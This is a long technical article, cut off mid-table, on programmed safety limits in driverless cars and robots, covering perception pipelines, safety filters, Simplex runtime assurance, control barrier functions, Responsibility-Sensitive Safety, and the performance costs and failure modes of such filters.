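# Programmed limits on perception and planning in autonomous systems

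## What autonomous systems do and where their limits are placed

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own movements for a time without a person steering it. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse robots, many drones and some weapons. The people who build, buy and regulate these machines usually program limits into them, such as a list of objects the machine may act on, a boundary on a map, a ban on certain paths, or a rule that it must stop when the software's confidence drops. Most of these limits serve one of two aims: control, meaning that people can hold the machine within bounds and halt it, or understandability, meaning that people can tell what it is doing and why. Pursuing either aim can reduce the machine's speed, its reach or the amount of work it finishes.

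Roboticists wanted such limits well before driverless cars reached public roads. Simmons (1994), in *Structured Control for Autonomous Robots*, argued that engineers have to put explicit constraints on planning, perception and action as robots grow more complex. He wanted to stop a robot's separate behaviours from interfering with one another, a reason that had little to do with human supervision.

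### From sensor data to braking

Suppose a driverless car is travelling along a city street at 36 km/h (10 metres per second) and another car is stopped in its lane 20 metres ahead. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical chain of steps between the sensors and the brakes.

Perception first turns camera images, laser (lidar) measurements and radar returns into a description of the surroundings, such as "car, stationary, 20 metres ahead, same lane", with a confidence score and the free space on either side marked. Prediction then forecasts where everything will be over the next several seconds. The stopped car will probably stay put, while a cyclist in the next lane may draw level. The planner uses both the description and the forecast to choose a path and a speed, either braking behind the stopped car or moving around it. Control converts that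 choice into steering, throttle and brake commands. As the car moves, the sensors deliver new data and the cycle repeats. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe the same loop in robots that pick up cups.

Time is tight. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the approval rules for driverless vehicles in the EU, defines time to collision in a case like this as distance divided by relative speed, so the car has 2.0 seconds. Braking at 4.05 m/s², a rate that some research planners use for emergencies, takes 12.3 metres from this speed. That leaves 7.7 metres, or about 0.77 seconds, for everything that has to happen before the brakes bite. Above roughly 46 km/h the same braking rate cannot stop the car within 20 metres, however fast the computer is. (Cars can brake harder than this on a dry road, at some cost to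 the passengers and to whoever is following.)

Robots built on the older "sense, plan, act" pattern had trouble with this kind of delay. Gat explains in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that information in those robots flowed one way, from sensors to world model to plan to motors, and planning took so long that the world could change and make the plan invalid before the robot had carried it out.

### Modular and end-to-end designs

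A modular system separates perception, prediction, planning and control into parts whose outputs engineers can inspect. If the car fails to brake, they can check whether perception missed the obstacle or the planner failed to respond to it, then repair or replace that part on its own. The weakness is that information can be lost when one part passes its output to the next. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* gives the example of a hand-designed vehicle record that holds the vehicle's type, its speed and whether its turn signal is on. If a stopped car's door is opening, a record like that has no field for it, so the planner never gets the information.

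Engineers train an end-to-end model as a single system that turns sensor data into a driving path or a control command. In his talk *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025), Ashok Elluswamy argues for this design using the example of an obstacle in the road. A car can brake early and gently or late and hard. The right choice depends on speed and situation, and Tesla's engineers found they could not write people's preferences as code. He also called the interface between perception and planning lossy, because it is hard to carry the uncertainty in a detection through to the plan.

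Modular and end-to-end designs overlap more than the marketing suggests. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, the robotaxi company, told an interviewer that "end-to-end" refers to how a system is trained, not to whether it has separate parts, according to Understanding AI. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts as end-to-end many systems that produce object lists or maps as a step towards planning a path. Waymo's own system mixes the two designs. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), training signals run through the whole model, but the model still outputs objects and road elements that other software can check. The choice of design does affect behaviour. *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (2026) shows both kinds of planner running side by side on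 one production car computer. In one frame, the modular path goes straight on while the end-to-end path slows and turns right, though a single frame isn't enough to judge which was better.

Programmed limits depend more on whether a system produces readable output they can act on than on how the system is labelled. A network that maps pixels directly to steering has no list of objects, so a rule about permitted objects can't be applied to it. Engineers can still restrict where a car that uses this network drives and check its commands, but the check needs a description of the scene from another source.

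### Four places for a limit

Engineers can limit recognition by restricting the classes of object that the machine may act on and by setting a confidence threshold below which the software abstains, or declines to classify. If the detector scores the stopped object 0.55 for "car" and the threshold is 0.6, the outcome depends on how the rest of the system handles the abstention. A weapon can safely do nothing about an object that isn't confirmed as a permitted target. A driverless car that did nothing about unconfirmed objects would hit them, so it has to treat the object ahead as a solid obstacle of unknown type. Thresholds also depend on accurate confidence scores, and Guan and colleagues caution that these can be badly calibrated in conditions unlike the training data, where a threshold would be most useful.

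Navigation limits apply before any particular obstacle appears. The operating domain is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system may act on its own. A geofence is a programmed boundary on a map that the machine may not cross, and a speed cap is the maximum speed it may travel. According to Elluswamy, Tesla's Austin service offered rides below 40 miles per hour with nobody in the passenger seat. At that speed, braking at 4.05 m/s² takes about 40 metres, twice the gap in the example, so a lower cap on streets with short sight lines can help more than a better planner. Under University of York guidance, developers should show that the vehicle is safe inside its defined conditions, that it detects when those conditions no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state. Boundaries can also change during a trip. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle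 Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that let local emergency officials declare a zone that driverless cars must leave.

The planner typically has several candidate paths, such as braking in lane, steering across the centre line to avoid an obstacle, or carrying on. Limits can rule out some of these paths in advance, as a ban on entering the oncoming lane would, or they can be applied to each path as it comes up. A component called a safety filter checks each proposed action and changes or replaces any that would break a set limit.

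*Mosaic* (2026), a framework that combines a rule-based planner with a learned one, describes a check built into both planners. If the software predicts a collision within 2.0 seconds for which the car would be at fault, and the car is moving at less than 5 m/s, it brakes at 4.05 m/s². The car in the example is travelling at 10 m/s, so this check would not fire even if the car were heading straight for the obstacle. *Mosaic* replaces the two built-in checks with one shared verifier that has no speed condition. The verifier discards any path that fails and moves on to the next best.

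A filter also needs data about the stopped car. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) puts a rule-based guard between an end-to-end model and the controls, and replaces any command that breaks a rule with the closest one that breaks none. The guard relies on the driving model's own readable outputs to represent the scene. This is practical and takes little computation, but if those outputs omit the stopped car, the guard has no basis for intervening. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate, AI-based layer that checks every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic law, and calls it independent. In Waymo's 2025 account, the driving model supplies signals for that validation, so the layer may be only partly independent.

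**Decision.** The last group of limits determines what happens when the main planner may not continue. A fallback, which the EU regulation calls a minimal risk manoeuvre, is the simpler behaviour that takes over, most often braking to a stop. A confirmation request is a question that the machine sends to a remote person before it continues. Nobody can open a video feed, understand the street and reply in two seconds, so the car has to stop before it sends a confirmation request. The EU regulation follows this order. A remote operator may confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is at a standstill, but may not drive the vehicle. The car would stop behind the obstacle, propose to pass across the centre line, and wait for an answer before moving.

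### Control and understandability

A car with an end-to-end model and a human supervisor can be easy to stop but hard to understand. In the supervised systems that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, the car does all the driving while a person watches the road, ready to take over at any moment. If the car holds its speed towards a stopped car, the supervisor can brake, but can't tell from the seat whether the network missed the obstacle, forecast that it would pull away, or planned a late swerve. Elluswamy responds that engineers can prompt the same network for a three-dimensional map of the scene or for its reasons in plain language, which helps with debugging. An explanation is faithful only if it states what produced the decision, and Guan and colleagues warn that a driving model's verbal rationale may not reflect how the model generates its path.

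Gat's history of robot design describes "running researcher syndrome", in which a robot takes a wrong turn and its researcher has to chase it to press the emergency stop button. These robots followed an explicit plan, much as a computer runs a program. A researcher could read the plan and find the fault, typically an earlier step whose unexpected result made the later steps inappropriate, but this did not help them stop the robot sooner. A passenger in a driverless car would be in the same position if the car displayed its intended path perfectly but had no brake pedal and was two seconds from an obstacle.

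So a limit that serves one aim may not serve the other. An emergency brake alone, for example, adds control but doesn't help people understand the machine's behavior. Engineers can learn a good deal from a log of rejected paths, though usually only afterwards. The verifier in *Mosaic* serves both aims to some extent, since it blocks the paths it rejects and engineers can trace each rejection to a particular component and reason. Designers can also aim for legible motion, which lets an observer infer the machine's goal quickly and correctly.

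### What limits cost

A capability cost is what a limit takes away. The costs fall into four kinds.

| Capability cost | What to count | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lower task success | Share of trips or tasks that the machine completes correctly | A ban on crossing the centre line leaves the car stuck, and the rider gets out |
| Slower action | Extra time per decision, or lower speed | Each 0.1 seconds of checking uses up one metre of road |
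| Narrower coverage | Places, speeds, weather or objects that the machine may no longer handle | The street lies outside the geofence, so no car comes |
| More stops | How often the machine halts or waits for a person | The car brakes for a drifting plastic bag as it would for a car |

Designers can trade these against each other. A smaller operating domain with fewer awkward streets reduces coverage but may well reduce stops too. A sensible rule can also prevent a system from completing its task. In Elluswamy's example, the best way around a puddle was through the empty oncoming lane, which a planner would normally have strong reasons to avoid. Limits that reduce capability can also affect safety. Guan and colleagues note that an over-cautious monitor can make a car freeze, and that emergency braking raises the risk of a rear-end crash if it triggers too often. A driverless car that halts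 in a live lane becomes an obstacle for the traffic behind it. Reducing human help can save time, but Gao and colleagues point out that withholding assistance a robot needs can undermine both safety and task completion.

Researchers often leave the drawbacks of safety filters out of their results. Guan and colleagues ask that papers on driving models report what triggers a safety filter, how often it intervenes, and how it affects progress, comfort and rule-breaking. Without this information, a low collision rate is hard to interpret, because a car can also avoid collisions by barely moving.

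### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has tried, but a theorem that the car always stops in time usually assumes that perception reported the obstacle. A simulator can run the 20-metre approach thousands of times with and without a limit. Simulation reveals most in a closed-loop test, where the planner's actions change what it meets next. However, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, point out that popular simulators move the surrounding traffic by simple rules or recorded tracks, and so miss much of how real drivers vary. An experiment with people can show whether a limit helps them predict or stop a machine under the conditions tested. Operating records show what happened on real streets, but seldom what the same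 fleet would have done without the limit. An incident report can trace one failure in detail, but does not show how often such failures happen. A legal text establishes what an institution requires, but other evidence is needed to show whether machines comply or whether anyone is safer as a result.

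## Proofs: what safety filters and formal driving rules guarantee

Road testing alone can't establish that a driverless car is far safer than a human driver. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) puts the human fatality rate at about one per million hours of driving and proposes a target a thousand times lower. Showing statistically that a car meets that target would take roughly 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again whenever they changed the planning software. The researchers, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, wanted a mathematical model of safe driving that engineers could check a planner against.

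Engineers usually can't prove anything useful about a large learned planner, so they tend to prove something about a much smaller component that can overrule it. The proof then holds whatever the planner proposes. Aerospace engineers call this approach runtime assurance.

### A capable controller and a verified backup

The standard arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller does the normal driving. It can be as complex as its designers like, but it has no safety guarantee. A high-assurance controller is a backup that keeps the machine safe, though perhaps slowly or clumsily. A decision module monitors the machine's state and the proposed action, switches control to the backup if the action may lead to danger, and switches it back once the machine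 is safe and stable.

The switching rule has to activate the backup while the backup can still prevent a collision. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car traveling at 100 miles per hour toward a wall two feet away, which hasn't crashed yet but which no controller can save. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the backup can keep the machine within the set of recoverable states from then on. The proof is by induction. The machine starts in a recoverable state, and the decision module allows an action only if the next state is also recoverable. Otherwise, it runs the backup, which keeps the machine in a recoverable state by definition. The proof doesn't depend on the planner, so engineers can replace the planner without redoing the proof.

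F-16 fighters carry a system of this kind, with the pilot as the high-performance controller. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report that its designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second, and "prevent collisions" third. To find out what counts as interference, researchers had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers had the system intervene with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Intervening too early could leave pilots with no protection at all, because one pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably lead them to switch the system off.

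The backup is the hard part to build. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the switching rule is limited by how well engineers can describe the region from which the backup can recover. If they can certify only a small part of that region, the rule switches to the backup in many situations that the machine could have handled without it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup in advance by using checks at run time instead. In one of its case studies, neural networks provably avoid collisions among groups of F-16s even though the networks sometimes output unsafe commands.

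The safety guarantee depends on the software running, however engineers establish that the backup is safe. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the backup and the decision module must execute correctly in every control cycle. An operating-system crash that stops either one voids the guarantee.

### Braking at 18.75 metres

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its braking rate:

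$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{15^2}{2 \times 6} = 18.75 \text{ m}$$

An ideal filter does nothing until the car is 18.75 metres from the obstacle, even if the car is heading straight for it. The filter then applies full braking, because this is the last point at which the car can still stop in time. A real filter checks only at intervals, so it has to act slightly sooner. The car covers 1.5 metres in a 0.1-second cycle, which moves the trigger out to 20.25 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the general version of this margin, which shrinks the recoverable region by the state's maximum rate of change multiplied by the cycle length.

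Engineers have three main ways of working out where the line lies.

**Reachable sets.** Before the car drives, the engineer works backwards from the collision states to find every state that leads to a collision whatever the controller does. The remaining states form the largest possible safe set. For one car and one fixed obstacle, the edge of this set is the curve $d = v^2/2b$, and the filter only has to look up which side of the curve the car is on. The method (usually a Hamilton–Jacobi calculation, after the equation it solves) gives the least restrictive filter, but the amount of computation grows rapidly with the number of variables. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, say that the exact calculation does not scale beyond six continuous dimensions. A car's position, heading and speed take up four of these, and one pedestrian's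 position takes up the other two. Neural networks can approximate the answer for larger problems, but without the formal guarantee.

**Control barrier functions.** Here the engineer writes down a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the car, $h = d - v^2/2b$, the distance left over after a full stop. At every control cycle the filter solves a small optimisation:

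$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \; \lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

The planner's proposed command is $u_{\text{des}}$, $U$ is the range of commands the hardware can carry out, and $u_{\text{act}}$ is the command that reaches the brakes. The filter picks the command closest to the proposal among those that satisfy the condition. The condition limits how fast the spare distance $h$ may shrink. This limit, set by $\alpha$, tightens as $h$ approaches zero, and at $h = 0$ the distance may not shrink at all.

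For the car, the condition sets an upper limit on acceleration, $u \le -b + \alpha b h / v$. With $\alpha = 1$ per second and an obstacle 30 metres away, the car has 11.25 metres to spare and the limit is −1.5 m/s². If the planner commands a constant speed, the filter brakes gently at 1.5 m/s². If the planner is already braking at 2 m/s², the filter changes nothing. At 18.75 metres the limit reaches −6 m/s², which is full braking. The ride is smoother than with a sudden switch, but the filter intervenes earlier. It starts to slow a car travelling at constant speed 33.75 metres from the obstacle with $\alpha = 1$, and 21.75 metres from it with $\alpha = 5$. Finding a suitable $h$ is easy for one car on a straight road but can be very hard in complicated surroundings.

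**Predictive filters** simulate ahead in every cycle instead of computing a safe set in advance. The filter simulates the proposed action for one step, followed by a safe manoeuvre such as full braking, and checks that the resulting path stays clear and ends in a state known to be safe, such as standstill. Holding speed for 0.1 seconds and then braking takes 20.25 metres, so the filter accepts the command at 30 metres and rejects it at 20. Some predictive filters search for the best escape path instead of testing a fixed one. Hobbs and colleagues consider simulation more practical than precomputed sets for complex machines, and easier to update when the surroundings change, but its forecasts become less accurate as they get longer. The forecast must still be long enough for the car to stop. Stopping takes 2.5 seconds at this speed, so a filter that simulates only 2 seconds and requires the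 path to end in standstill would reject every command, even on an empty road.

### A 3-metre error

All three calculations use a measured distance. Suppose perception places the obstacle 3 metres further away than it is. The ideal filter brakes when the measured distance is 18.75 metres, but the real distance is then only 15.75 metres. The car's speed at the obstacle is

$$\sqrt{15^2 - 2 \times 6 \times 15.75} = 6 \text{ m/s}$$

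The car hits the obstacle at about 22 km/h even though it followed its rule exactly. If the error is in the other direction, the car brakes 3 metres too early and stops 3 metres short, which is only a nuisance.

If engineers can show that the error never exceeds 3 metres, they can restore the guarantee by moving the trigger to a measured 21.75 metres. The car will then sometimes stop 6 metres short, which is a modest loss of capability. But the guarantee now depends on a bound on perception error that the filter's own proof does not establish. Old data, a problem that Gao and colleagues also raise, produces the same kind of error. At 15 m/s, a measurement 0.2 seconds old is off by 3 metres.

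A wrong model of the car can also cause a collision. If a wet road cuts the available braking from 6 to 5 m/s², the car that starts braking 18.75 metres from the obstacle reaches it at 6.1 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system departs from it significantly.

Designers can also account for uncertainty in the check itself. *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2023) compares a monitor that uses the best estimate of the state with one that weighs every state the machine might be in. Suppose the tracking software gives a 70 percent chance that the obstacle is 20 metres away and a 30 percent chance that it is 17 metres away. The first monitor rates the car safe. The second gives a 70 percent probability of safety, which few designers would accept. Its result still depends on how accurate the tracking software's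 probabilities are.

### Shields for discrete actions

Engineers can use a shield for machines that choose from a short list of actions, such as "left", "right" and "wait". Oh and colleagues distinguish a shield, which works on a finite, simplified version of the world, from a safety filter, which usually works directly on continuous quantities such as speed.

Suppose a robot is driving down a warehouse aisle divided into cells. At each step it can lower its speed by one, keep it, or raise it by one, and it then moves as many cells as its new speed. If it is moving at speed 3 with two free cells before an obstacle, it can no longer avoid a crash. Even if it slows down at every step, its first move takes it two cells, right up to the obstacle, and its second takes it one more, into the obstacle.

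An algorithm finds such states by marking every collision state, then repeatedly marking any state whose actions all lead to marked states, until it finds no more. The shield removes any action that leads to a marked state. At speed 2 with five free cells, speeding up would put the robot at speed 3 with two cells left, so the shield removes "speed up" and leaves "hold" and "slow down". Engineers can see which actions the robot may take in any state and why, which is harder with a barrier function. But the simplification restricts the robot somewhat more than necessary. If the cells are 5 metres long and the software rounds every position towards the obstacle, the shield may intervene up to 5 metres early.

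### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Unlike walls, other cars can brake, swerve or pull out. For traffic, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that turn common sense, such as not hitting the car in front, into inequalities. They concede that collisions can't always be avoided, because a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbouring car steers into it. RSS therefore aims to guarantee only that the car will never *cause* an accident.

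The rule for following another car in the same lane assumes a bad but reasonable case. The front car brakes as hard as the rules allow for. The rear car takes a response time $\rho$ to react, accelerates throughout that time, and then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate. The safe gap is the distance that avoids a collision in that case:

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r \rho + \tfrac{1}{2} a_{\text{accel}}\, \rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2\, b_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\, b_{\text{front}}} \right]_+$$

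The speeds of the rear and front cars are $v_r$ and $v_f$, the rear car's acceleration before braking is $a_{\text{accel}}$, and the two braking rates are $b_{\text{rear}}$ and $b_{\text{front}}$. The bracket with the plus sign means a negative result counts as zero. If the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the rear car must start braking at $b_{\text{rear}}$ or harder within $\rho$ seconds and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

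The proof resembles the Simplex one. When the gap first becomes unsafe, it is still exactly long enough for the response to work, so the episode ends with a safe gap or a standstill, without contact. The same argument then covers the next episode. A car surrounded by others can apply the rule to each of them separately and follow the strictest limit on acceleration. This works only because the rules never conflict. If RSS also required front cars to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, a car in the middle could face two requirements it couldn't meet at once. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later formally proved the distance rules for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching head-on, treating the two cases separately.

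The RSS rules cover cases that a time-to-collision trigger misses. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) describe a car travelling at 10 m/s behind another at 9.99 m/s. An emergency brake that waits until collision is 2 seconds away would let the rear car come within 2 centimetres of the front car. RSS requires a larger gap, based on what would happen if the front car braked.

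For example, two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, one behind the other. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, covering 10.25 metres and reaching 21 m/s before it brakes. The front car brakes at its maximum of 8 m/s² and stops in 25 metres. The only value left to choose is the rear car's assumed braking. At 4 m/s² it needs a further 55.1 metres to stop, and at 6 m/s² it needs 36.75 metres.

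| Assumed braking by the rear car | Required gap | Gap in time | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 40.4 m | 2.0 s | about 1,590 |
| 6 m/s² | 22.0 m | 1.1 s | about 2,670 |

The last column assumes 5-metre cars all travelling at 20 m/s with exactly the required gap, so its figures are upper limits, not traffic forecasts. The cars and road are the same in both rows and the proof is equally valid for both, but changing one assumption about braking reduces the lane's capacity by 40 percent.

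*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) treats the rear car's rate as the hardest *comfortable* braking, which would widen the gap further, to 59 metres at 3 m/s². The assumed braking of the front car matters just as much. If designers assumed no limit on it, they would have to treat every car ahead as already stopped. With 6 m/s² for the rear car, the gap would then grow to 47 metres and the lane would carry about 1,380 cars an hour. But if designers choose the 22-metre gap and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the rear car could hit it at up to about 7.7 m/s, or 28 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these numbers, which seems right, since mathematics can't determine how much traffic a society will give up to guard against rarer, harder braking.

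Hidden objects force a similar compromise. A car following another at 30 m/s can't see whether a stopped vehicle lies beyond it. To be able to stop for one, the car would need a gap of about 45 metres, even if it braked very hard, at 10 m/s². Motorway drivers often keep less. RSS therefore allows a car to assume that the car ahead is keeping its own safe distance. If that car swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle, the follower may crash while obeying every rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that no one may be clearly responsible for such a crash. They prove that no collisions occur if *every* road user follows the rules, but no road with human drivers meets that condition.

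### Two theorems about lost performance

The drawbacks described so far come from particular margins and assumptions, but two recent theorems address the drawbacks of filtering in general. Both concern reinforcement learning, in which software learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by trying to maximize its return, the total reward with later rewards counting for less.

Engineers have often assumed that a filter holds a learning system back. Oh and colleagues prove that it need not. Their theorem concerns a perfect filter, meaning one that steps in only when an action would take the machine out of the largest possible safe set. The policy trains with this filter in place and later runs with the same filter. If the trained policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return available in the filtered world, its return is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best that *any* safe policy could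 achieve:

$$V_{\text{filtered}}(s) \ge V^*_{\text{safe}}(s) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every safe starting state } s$$

A perfect filter never alters a safe action, so every safe policy can run unchanged in the filtered world. It also replaces any unsafe action a policy proposes with a safe one. A policy trained in the filtered world therefore has every safe behaviour available to it, and no unsafe ones.

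The theorem holds only if training starts in safe states, the dynamics stay fixed, and the filter is perfect. A filter that assumes a car can brake at only 4 m/s² when it can brake at 6 forbids a range of safe gaps, and the theorem doesn't cover the resulting loss of performance. The comparison is also with the best *safe* policy, so late delivery of a parcel doesn't count as a loss if delivering it on time would require leaving the safe set.

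Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks, using a small car that had to either reach a goal or drive quickly in a circle without touching walls or pillars. A predictive filter allowed no violations in either task across five training runs. A filter based on a neural approximation of the safe set allowed some, but fewer than occurred with two standard methods that used no filter. With either filter, the final return was at least as high as with those methods. The predictive filter also sped up learning on the circling task, probably because the car lost less time to crashes. These results support the theorem well, but the environment was easy because the obstacles stood still and the car could always make itself safe by stopping.

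Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, ask a different question. They take a policy that has already learned its task, add a filter afterwards, and bound how much return it can lose:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon\,\sqrt{2\bar\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The loss is the original policy's return minus the filtered policy's return. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count, and $\epsilon$ is the most that a single action can raise or lower the return compared with the policy's usual behaviour. $\bar\delta$ is an upper bound on how far the filter shifts the policy's choices in any state, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies the difference between two probability distributions. The loss is small if the filter rarely has to change the policy's choices much.

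The bound is correct but loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, $\epsilon = 1$ and a small shift of $\bar\delta = 0.01$, it permits a loss of about 1,400. If each step earns between 0 and 1 point, the highest possible return is 100, so the bound rules out no possible loss. To guarantee a loss under 10 points, $\bar\delta$ would have to be about 0.0000005. The bound doesn't apply when a filter always outputs one exact command while the original policy spreads its choices over a continuous range, because the divergence is then infinite.

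Their parking simulations are more informative than the formula. Without obstacles, the unfiltered policy earned an average return of 528. With a wall blocking the policy's preferred route and a filter looking 2 seconds ahead, Jun and Joa's own filter earned 366 and reached a parking space in all 50 runs. A simpler filter, which tracked only the preferred route, earned 213 and never reached a space because it stopped by the wall. Neither filter allowed a collision. Some of the drop from 528 comes from the obstacles themselves, since any safe driver would have to go around them. The experiment still shows how much the lost return depends on whether the filter can choose a different route when the first is blocked.

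The two theorems are compatible because they make different comparisons. Oh and colleagues compare a policy trained with its filter against the best safe alternative, while Jun and Joa compare a policy before and after adding a filter. Together, the results suggest that engineers should train planners with the filter on and make it as permissive as they can justify.

### What the guarantees assume

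| Guarantee | A correct model | Accurate state estimates | An available safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex: the machine stays recoverable | The backup behaves as engineers modelled it and runs in every cycle | Errors are too small to mistake a lost state for a recoverable one | The backup works from every recoverable state |
| Reachable-set and barrier filters: the state stays in the safe set | Real braking and steering match the equations | Errors stay within the margin | Some command within the hardware's limits keeps the machine in the set |
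| Predictive filter: a clear path to a safe state exists | The forecast holds for the whole simulated path | The simulation starts from the true state | The filter finds an escape path in every cycle; Jun and Joa's version does not guarantee this |
| Shield: the machine never enters a marked state | The finite version includes everything that can happen | The software places the machine in the right cell | Every unmarked state has at least one permitted action |
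| RSS: the car never causes the collision | Other road users stay within the assumed braking, speed and behaviour | The car detects every relevant road user and measures the gap correctly | The car can brake at the assumed rate after the response time |
| Oh and colleagues: no loss against the best safe policy | The dynamics never change | The filter knows the true state | A perfect filter exists and every run starts in a safe state |
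| Jun and Joa: limited loss against the unfiltered policy | The limits on $\epsilon$ and $\bar\delta$ are true ones | The policy and filter both act on the true state | The filter can always find a permitted path |

Accurate state estimates are probably the hardest of these assumptions to meet for a car in traffic, because engineers can measure a car's brakes on a test track but can't list everything a camera might miss.

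### When the filter shares the planner's mistake

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a robot approaching a partly hidden obstacle. The robot's internal record loses the obstacle's location, its model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses that path, and the robot reacts too late to stop. A filter that reads the same record would not help, because with no obstacle recorded, the distance $d$ is effectively unlimited, $h$ is large, and the filter approves the command.

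Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables two protections at once. It is a particular risk when a filter works inside a learned model. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes the usual structure, in which an encoder compresses camera images and other measurements into a short numerical code that the planner works on. Wang and colleagues warn that compression can discard information about a hazard or give the same code to two different situations. A filter that uses the code inherits these errors, as the rule-based guard described earlier does when it reads the driving model's outputs.

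As a remedy, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call for at least two independent subsystems, each able to detect any object. If each misses a dangerous object about once in 30,000 hours, and the misses are unrelated, both will miss in the same hour roughly once in a billion hours. If the same fog or the same gap in the training data causes both misses, the combined rate could be as bad as once in 30,000 hours. The billion-hour figure therefore depends almost entirely on independence, and two networks trained on similar data may not be very independent.

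Another approach is to make the filter detect when its predictions may be unreliable. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a filter that tracks the uncertainty of its predictions and halts the system when it can't keep that uncertainty below a threshold. Halting was reasonable in a test with the block-stacking game Jenga, but a car in a live lane may have no equally safe alternative to driving on. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) instead adjusts the filter's caution according to confidence, using a family of filters that all meet the same basic safety condition. The guarantee holds under any such adjustment, but only while the assumptions about the operating domain are true.

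A filter with bad data can also create danger. Hobbs and colleagues note that with a faulty navigation unit, the F-16 system could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore added monitors that block the automatic recovery when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The block removes protection when something has already gone wrong, which is acceptable with a conscious pilot on board but much less so in a vehicle with no one to take over.

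### Safe driving that fails the mission

A machine can obey every safety limit and still not do its job, like the parking filter that stopped by the wall. The commands that the filter receives can also be faulty. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, inserted faults into a simulated vehicle's high-level commands. Some made it skip a required checkpoint, some sent it into a restricted zone, and others used too much of its fuel budget for it to finish. These faults need not cause a near miss, so a filter that checks only distance, time to collision and road edges can fail to detect them.

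A Simplex monitor of that kind detected none of the mission faults in 108 runs, and the vehicle completed its mission 44 percent of the time, the same as with no monitor. Tsai and Hariri's own monitor also simulated whether the vehicle could still reach its remaining checkpoints and goal within budget. With this monitor, the success rate rose to 73 percent, and the rate of restricted-zone violations fell from 0.31 to 0.15. With a one-step lookahead, the monitor triggered the fallback about three times as often as with a four-step lookahead, and the vehicle completed only 52 percent of missions. However, the four-step version rejected 8 percent of feasible commands in runs without faults.

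The monitor had triggered the fallback in all 30 runs that still failed. The fallback could only slow down and follow its lane, so it couldn't make up for a missed checkpoint. In 24 of the 30 runs, the vehicle also broke a basic driving-safety limit, often in dense traffic.

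## Measured limits on object recognition

A safety filter can brake only for obstacles that the perception system reports, and engineers have to measure how often it reports them because no theorem establishes this. Engineers also limit recognition in five main ways, each of which gives a human supervisor some information but hides other information.

| Limit | How it works | What a supervisor gets | What it hides |
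|---|---|---|---|
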